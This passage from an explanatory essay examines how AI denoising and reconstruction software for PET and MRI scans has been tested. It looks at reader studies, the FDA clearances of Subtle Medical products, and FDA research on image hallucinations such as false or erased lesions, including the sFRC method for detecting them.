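The most direct tally comes from a test of a different product, NUCLARITY, a PET denoiser from the company Nuclivision. In *Low-count whole-body PET denoising with deep learning*, Maes, Carron, DeKeyser and colleagues (2025) tested it on 65 scans from three European hospitals. They discarded half the counts from each scan, processed the rest, and compared the result with the full scan. For each patient, three readers who did not know which version they were viewing counted the abnormalities they saw in each of six body regions, for a total of 390 regions.

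At least two of the three readers found something abnormal in 71 regions on the full scans. On the enhanced scans, they found 70 of these and marked as abnormal two regions that had been normal on the full scans. Sensitivity and specificity were both about 99%.

A later, unblinded review attributed all three to differences in how the images were read. The missed finding was a spot in bone, probably not disease, that was about 25% fainter after processing but still visible. The reviewer saw no clear sign that the software had created either of the two new findings.

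That is encouraging, but 71 regions is a small sample. One miss in 71 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6.5%, so the result doesn't rule out the 5% that worried Oakden-Rayner, even with all the diseases pooled. Only five of the abnormal regions were livers, and only two were spleens. Counting by region also hides some losses, because a region with five lesions still counts as abnormal if one disappears.

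Results varied more between readers than between the two versions of a scan. All three readers agreed on whether a region was normal in only 313 of the 390 regions on the full scans, and each reader's lesion counts on the two versions generally matched better than two readers' counts on the same version. This is reassuring about the size of the software's effect. But doctors already miss or overcall lesions on ordinary scans, so a few more errors from software would be hard to notice, and a rare failure could go undetected for years.

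Maes and colleagues found something very like the mechanism in the post. In two patients, the software considerably smoothed a small lymph node with very high uptake, lowering its measured peak. Their explanation is that the network may have been unable to distinguish the signal from noise caused by the limited number of counts. This is the averaging described earlier, which pulls a bright signal towards the more ordinary possibility. The lesions were among the hottest in the study, rather than rare dots at the edge of visibility.

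Three of the authors worked for Nuclivision and held shares in it. Two more were advisers with shares, and one of them was also a reader in the study. The paper reports that "diagnostic accuracy" was preserved, but its standard was the full scan rather than a confirmed diagnosis, so "agreement" is the better word.

The results from Maes and colleagues apply to a 50% reduction in counts. They point to an American study by Chaudhari and colleagues that claimed success with a 75% reduction, the figure in Subtle Medical's early advertising. The American hospitals started with significantly more counts, and Maes and colleagues cite European research, including the Turin and Caen studies, for the view that such a large cut is not feasible in Europe. A claim of "four times faster" therefore means little unless the quality of the normal scan is known.

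### False lesions that look real

Oakden-Rayner's examples described denoisers removing signs of disease, but denoisers can also add false ones. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026), a position statement known as the DREAM report, shows a PET scan in which a denoiser created false lesions, and a heart scan with false abnormalities made with SPECT, a related technique. The PET example came from a research method designed to generate brain MRI scans, not from SubtlePET or any other commercial product. The report doesn't estimate how often such errors happen.

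Xia and colleagues use "hallucination" only for convincing things that the software adds. They call a deleted lesion an "illusion" and leave it outside the report's scope, although they accept that it is clinically significant. They note that other researchers count both as hallucinations, and list as an example the report on the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a contest in reconstructing MRI scans from reduced raw data. The difference matters when comparing studies, because a product could score perfectly on the DREAM definition while erasing the disease that Oakden-Rayner was worried about.

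In an early version of the statement, *DREAM*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) ran two denoisers on the same low-count PET scans. One was a diffusion model, which builds up its image by removing noise in many small steps. It gave clearer anatomy and better-looking images than the other network but was more likely to invent false content. A reader asked to score image quality would probably have preferred it. The comparison shows a few examples and doesn't measure a rate, but it raises a problem for studies like the UCSF one, which relied mostly on scores for appearance.

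Like the post, the review *AI for PET image reconstruction* says that doctors lose a warning when visible grain is removed. It adds that conventional reconstruction could also turn a spike of noise into an apparent lesion or smooth a real one away. It suggests giving doctors extra images that show how uncertain each part of the picture is, but notes that they would then have more images to read.

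Xia and colleagues suggest that experts who score an image should also draw a box around each suspected false feature and describe it in a few words, because a score alone can't capture the complexity of these errors. The experts would often need a reference scan, since even experienced readers can be fooled without one. The team knew of no collection of nuclear medicine images labelled this way.

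## What later FDA clearances tested and what FDA scientists advise

Subtle Medical submitted new versions of its software to the FDA several times after 2019. The published tests changed little at first, but they changed considerably once the company wanted the software to process accelerated scans.

### Updates in 2021 and 2023

In February 2021 the FDA cleared a second version of SubtleMR by comparison with the first. The clearance extended noise reduction to the abdomen, pelvis, prostate, breast and musculoskeletal system, and sharpening to head scans with contrast, on which sharpened images later scored worse than standard ones at UCSF. The inputs were still standard-of-care images. According to the summary on Innolitics, Subtle Medical used the same test methods and acceptance criteria as in 2019. None of the criteria concern finding cancer, a common reason for ordering a breast or prostate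 MRI.

The version that the FDA cleared in May 2023 had a new denoising network and a new way of training it. The older network had learned to match the pixel values and local structure of good images. The new one also trained on a "perceptual" measure, which compares patterns detected by a second network and so favours output that looks right. This substantially changed what the software learns to do, but the company's test methods stayed the same, as the text on Innolitics shows. The SNR threshold was still 5%. The wording for small structures now required their visibility to be "non-inferior" on average, and the company published no margin.

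A September 2021 update to SubtlePET also added four tracers, two of them for prostate cancer. A new tracer matters more for a trained network than for a filter designed by an engineer, because the network relies on what is typical in its training images, and each tracer lights up different organs. Subtle Medical updated the network for the new tracers. Its evidence, according to Innolitics, was software testing and another bench test of noise reduction, which the company described in nearly the same words as in 2018, again without naming the metrics.

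### SubtleHD and accelerated MRI

On 12 February 2025 the FDA cleared SubtleHD (K243250), which reduces noise and sharpens MRI scans of any part of the body. It accepts standard-of-care images or accelerated scans, so the product's description now includes the use Oakden-Rayner had predicted. In the summary published with the FDA's letter (FDA, 2025), Subtle Medical reports testing on scans shortened by up to 80%. By the square-root rule, a scan shortened by 80% has about 45% of the normal SNR.

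The measured criteria were stricter than SubtleMR's. SNR had to rise by at least 40% in at least 90% of the dataset, a gain that would otherwise take about twice the scanning time (1.4² ≈ 1.96). But the company measured SNR in uniform regions, where a filter that erased every small feature would score very well. A separate check for over-smoothing used gradient entropy, which is low when an image has a few strong edges on a flat background and higher when edges are blurred. Erasing a faint lesion removes its weak edges, which tends to lower the entropy, so this check wouldn't detect the loss either.

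Subtle Medical also ran a reader study with 205 input image series and their 205 enhanced versions. Radiologists who did not know which was which scored them from 1 to 4 for perceived SNR, overall quality and diagnostic confidence (a single score), visibility of small structures, and artefacts. They did not look for disease or compare their findings with a diagnosis. The study compared each enhanced image with its own input, so if an accelerated scan had already lost a lesion, neither version would show it and the scores could not reveal the loss.

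For the first three scores, the enhanced images had to be "statistically significantly better" or "not statistically significantly different". The company used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. A product fails only if its images score significantly worse, which is less likely to be detected in a small or noisy study. With five pairs, the product could not fail even if all five got worse, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

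With 205 pairs, this study is a better test, but it is still lenient. Suppose small structures became one grade harder to see in 10 series (about 5%), one grade easier in four, and did not change in the rest. The p-value would be above 0.1, and the product would pass. A proper non-inferiority test, with a margin fixed in advance, would be stricter.

SubtleHD also met the stricter artefact criterion, which did not allow the software to add any artefact that could affect diagnosis. But blinded readers can only report artefacts they recognise, so they would not report a false structure that looks like real anatomy.

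### What the reference image does to PSNR

Subtle Medical also measured how close the enhanced images came to a reference image, using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Despite the name, it measures error:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

Here M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference from the reference. The unit is the decibel (dB). A rise of 10 dB means the squared error has fallen to a tenth, and a rise of 3 dB means it has roughly halved. The company used three kinds of reference and got very different results.

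| Reference image | Pairs | Average change in PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| A separate standard-of-care scan | 97 | −0.307 dB (not significant) |
| The same standard scan after SubtleHD processing | 97 | +0.583 dB |
| The scanner maker's AI reconstruction of the same raw data | 471 | +3.844 dB |

The largest gain means squared error fell by nearly 60%, and the small loss means it rose by about 7%. Subtle Medical attributes the poor result mainly to misalignment. The patient breathes and moves between the two scans, so the images never match exactly. Contrast can also differ slightly, and the standard scan has its own noise and blur.

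This explanation is plausible because sharpening an edge that sits one pixel away from its position in the reference can increase the error. A blurred edge overlaps with the reference more than a sharp one does. So the result is not evidence that SubtleHD damages images. However, the separate standard scan was the only reference with independent information about the patient, and PSNR did not improve against it.

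The other two references are less informative than they look. Running the standard scan through SubtleHD removes some noise, but SubtleHD could also remove the same kinds of small features from both images, which would make them agree better. In the aligned set, the reference was another neural network's reconstruction of the same incomplete data. The 3.844 dB gain shows that SubtleHD's output resembles that network's output, but a lesion missing from both would not lower the score. The company says these references represent standard-of-care quality. That may fairly describe their appearance, but they are not full-length scans.

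### Lesion counts in SubtleHD-PET

The FDA cleared SubtleHD-PET (K254013) on 14 May 2026, according to Innolitics' *SubtleHD-PET (1.x)*. It works with any tracer and accepts accelerated scans. One of its two networks uses only the PET images, and the other also uses the CT scan from the same session. In the FDA's *SubtleHD-PET 510(k) Summary* (2026), Subtle Medical describes a test set that included scans with as few as 10% of the usual counts. This matches the reduction in Oakden-Rayner's MRI example and is well below the quarter counts in the company's early advertising.

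This time the primary criteria included disease detection. Nuclear medicine physicians compared lesion counts on enhanced and standard-of-care images, and the product would pass only if they found "no false positives or false negatives", so an average over many images could not hide a single detected error. They read 203 studies (examinations) for the PET-only network and 122 for the PET/CT network, and both networks passed. Of the tests that Subtle Medical has published for its clearances, this one comes closest to what Oakden-Rayner asked for.

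The physicians viewed the two versions side by side, which let them check each lesion individually. But a reader who has just seen a lesion on the standard image knows where to look on the enhanced one, and may find a faint spot they would otherwise have missed. In a hospital, the doctor reading an accelerated scan would have no standard image to compare it with.

A perfect score is also less surprising with this design than in the NUCLARITY test, where readers assessed the versions separately and differences in reading alone produced three mismatches. Subtle Medical does not give the number of readers, lesions or low-count examinations. It also does not say whether biopsy or follow-up confirmed the lesions.

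Even taken at face value, zero failures in 203 examinations leaves some room for error. The highest failure rate p compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)²⁰³ = 0.05,

which gives about 1.5% per examination. For the 122 examinations it is about 2.4%. Those limits apply to the whole mixture of patients. If 10 of the 203 had a particular disease, a clean result in those 10 would be compatible with losing it in up to 26% of patients, and it would take 59 cases to bring the limit down to 5%. The test set included patients with lymphoma, head and neck cancer, epilepsy and heart muscle disease, but the summary has no results for each condition. Lesion counts also suit some conditions better than others. In epilepsy, for example, doctors often use PET to look for an area of the brain with unusually low uptake, not for a bright spot to count.

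The measurements were less uniform than the perfect reader result. PSNR rose on average by 1.935 dB with the PET-only network and 1.215 dB with the PET/CT network, but another measure of error got worse on some scans. The highest uptake in a lesion changed by less than 3% on average for most tracers. With the PET/CT network, it fell by 6.74% for one of the prostate cancer tracers, which could matter when doctors compare a tumour's uptake over time. Subtle Medical also found weaker performance with one PET reconstruction method and advised caution when using the product with it. The 2018 SubtlePET summary had no warning as specific or useful to a hospital.

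### A definition based on plausibility

In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, FDA scientists Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the output. It is "impactful" if it harms performance on the task and "benign" if it has no significant effect. An obvious streak across a CT scan is an error but not a hallucination, even if it ruins the scan. The definition can include erased lesions, which the DREAM report leaves out, because a scan with a lesion missing can look entirely normal. It also covers other kinds of AI, such as a program that adds a false diagnosis to a patient's record.

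Under this definition, the same error may be a hallucination to a patient and an obvious mistake to a radiologist. It may also be benign in one examination and impactful in another. An extra dark dot in the scalp probably doesn't matter to a doctor looking for a brain tumour, but one in the brain could suggest a bleed.

Granstedt and colleagues worry about plausible errors because doctors are less likely to catch them. They argue that an AI device could therefore lead to worse outcomes for patients than a conventional one, even if it made fewer harmful errors. This is a more general form of Oakden-Rayner's point about the "safety net". Whether outcomes would be worse depends on the size of each effect, and the paper gives no measured figures. As an invented example, suppose AI halved the number of harmful errors but doctors went from catching 80% of them to catching 40%. The number that got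 through would rise by half, from 20 to 30 for every 100 harmful errors made by the conventional device.

The paper also covers ways to reduce hallucinations. One is to stop the network from changing anything the scanner measured, so that it fills in only what is missing. The filled-in parts can still be wrong, and a post-processor can't do this because it has no raw data. Another is to add noise during training, which makes the network more stable but less accurate. Granstedt and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "can not be fully removed" from neural networks, but add that AI need not be perfect to be useful. They recommend testing on several clinical tasks, using images from patients whose diagnosis is known from follow-up.

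### Good-looking images with less information

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) addresses doctors more directly. One of its five authors, Robert Ochs of the FDA's radiological health office, is almost certainly the Robert A. Ochs named on SubtlePET's 2018 clearance letter, reproduced on Innolitics, as director of the Division of Radiological Health. Michael D. O'Hara signed that letter on Ochs's behalf. The paper gives the authors' own views and is not FDA policy.

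Delfino and colleagues describe three ways to judge an image: measure it, ask readers how good it looks, or test whether readers can do a particular task with it, such as finding a tumour. To show how these can give different results, they added an artificial lesion to a brain MRI and reconstructed the image from a quarter and an eighth of the raw data, each time once with a conventional method and once with a neural network. Both methods showed the lesion at a quarter of the data, but neither did at an eighth.

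The network did no worse than the conventional method at keeping the lesion. But at an eighth of the data, the conventional image looked too poor to use, while the network's image looked fit for diagnosis. The network's image without the lesion even had a lower measured error than the conventional image that still showed it. This is one artificial example, but in it the fast scan lost the information and the AI made the loss harder to notice, two effects that the 2019 post tended to treat as one.

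Their clinical example is Jensen and colleagues' CT study of cancer that had spread to the liver. Readers found 159 of 161 lesions (98.8%) on standard-dose scans with conventional reconstruction, but only 136 (84.5%) on low-dose scans with AI reconstruction. Yet the readers gave the AI images a higher average quality score (3.6 out of 5, against 3.4), and the SNR in the lesions was higher too (4.2 against 3.5).

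An SNR gain of 20% would have passed SubtleMR's 5% criterion, and the quality scores would have met Subtle Medical's standard for SubtleHD. This is the clearest evidence that such criteria can pass images on which doctors miss more disease. It doesn't show that either product has this fault. Jensen's study involved CT and a different kind of software, and it changed the dose and the reconstruction together, so nobody can say how many of the missed lesions were due to the AI. But the combined result is what matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt both changes.

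False additions have also appeared in patients' scans. Delfino and colleagues cite a 30-year-old man whose AI-reconstructed hip MRI showed cartilage damage he did not have. They advise doctors to find out when AI has processed an image and to consider whether the technology suits the clinical question.

### Why the FDA seldom asks for tests of diagnosis

The same paper explains the FDA's reasoning. Most imaging devices have general indications, such as reducing noise in MRI scans, and doctors use the images for a huge number of purposes. By law and policy, the FDA tries to ask for the "least burdensome" evidence, and a clinical study for every purpose would not meet that standard. The agency also tries to ask for similar evidence for similar products and accepts that measurements can sometimes replace clinical tests. A company that wants to claim a specific use can submit data for it.

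This is a good answer to a demand for a trial in every disease, but a weaker one to Oakden-Rayner's proposal for a short list of high-risk features, which would be far less work. The authors' own example also casts some doubt on relying on measurements, because the image that had lost the lesion had the lower measured error. They acknowledge this problem and call for better measurements that could stand in for clinical tasks. They also warn doctors not to assume that anyone has evaluated every use of a device with a general indication.

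Oakden-Rayner conceded in 2019 that a thin public summary doesn't necessarily mean the FDA's review was thin. A team quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* criticises the evidence for these devices but similarly says that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because the agency also has non-public sources such as reports from manufacturers. The team adds that doctors' inability to read those sources is a real problem in itself.

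However, Delfino and colleagues write that companies seeking a general indication usually do not provide information about specific clinical tasks. The unpublished pages for the early products are therefore unlikely to contain large studies of diagnostic accuracy. Subtle Medical did count lesions for SubtleHD-PET, and the public summary included that test.

### A method for finding hallucinations

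Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, offer a measurement that looks for local errors. All four authors work at the FDA, though this paper too gives their own views. The name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation, and the method works as follows:

1. Take an AI-processed image and a reference image of the same anatomy, made by a conventional method from a full set of data.
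2. Divide both into matching small patches, for example 64 by 64 pixels, so that a good match elsewhere cannot hide a local error.
3. Use a Fourier transform to split each patch into levels of detail, from broad shapes to fine texture. These levels form rings around the centre of the transformed patch.
4. For each ring, calculate how well the two patches agree. A value of 1 means a perfect match.
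5. Find the level of detail at which agreement first falls below a set value, such as 0.5. If this happens too early, while the detail is still fairly coarse, flag the patch.

For the fourth step, if F₁ and F₂ are the transformed patches, the agreement in a ring is

FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²),

where each sum covers the points in the ring and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. Broad shapes nearly always agree, and the finest texture is mostly noise, which never does. In the problems that the team studied, hallucinations showed up in between. To decide what counts as "too early", developers start with patches that experts or a mathematical method have already identified as hallucinated, and set the cut-off just above the level at which those patches fail.

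The team tested two networks that restored CT images from versions with a quarter of the resolution in each direction. They used 188 images from one patient, divided into 12,032 patches. On images unlike those in its training data, the first network had 787 flagged patches (6.5%). The second had a PSNR more than 2 dB higher, but 901 flagged patches (7.5%). The better PSNR therefore brought no reduction in flagged errors, though Kc and colleagues acknowledge that the extra flags may be false alarms, so the second network may not have hallucinated more. In one flagged area, the first network made fat look like air, which can be a sign of serious disease when it appears in the wrong place.

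In MRI, the team tested a network trained on adults on four brain images of children. With a third of the raw data, conventional reconstruction without AI had 60 flagged patches out of 196, and the network reduced that to 43. With half the data, conventional reconstruction had only 22. The network therefore repaired some of the damage from the faster scan, but collecting more data helped more. A non-AI method that also fills in missing data had 42 flagged patches, almost the same as the network, so the problem isn't unique to neural networks.

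These percentages are not error rates for commercial products. The tests were small, the cut-off affects the count, and many flagged errors would not change a diagnosis. The method also missed some errors that the team could see. Its main limitation is that it needs a reference image, so it cannot check a patient's accelerated scan in routine use, when no full scan exists.

Developers could use it before release if they have a suitable reference. SubtleHD's aligned pairs would not work as they stand, because their references were AI reconstructions of incomplete data, and its separately acquired pairs could trigger false alarms wherever the patient had moved between scans. Alignment is easier in PET, where pairs made by discarding counts match exactly. However, Kc and colleagues warn that random noise may interfere with the method when it is used on denoisers, and that developers may need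 to retune it.
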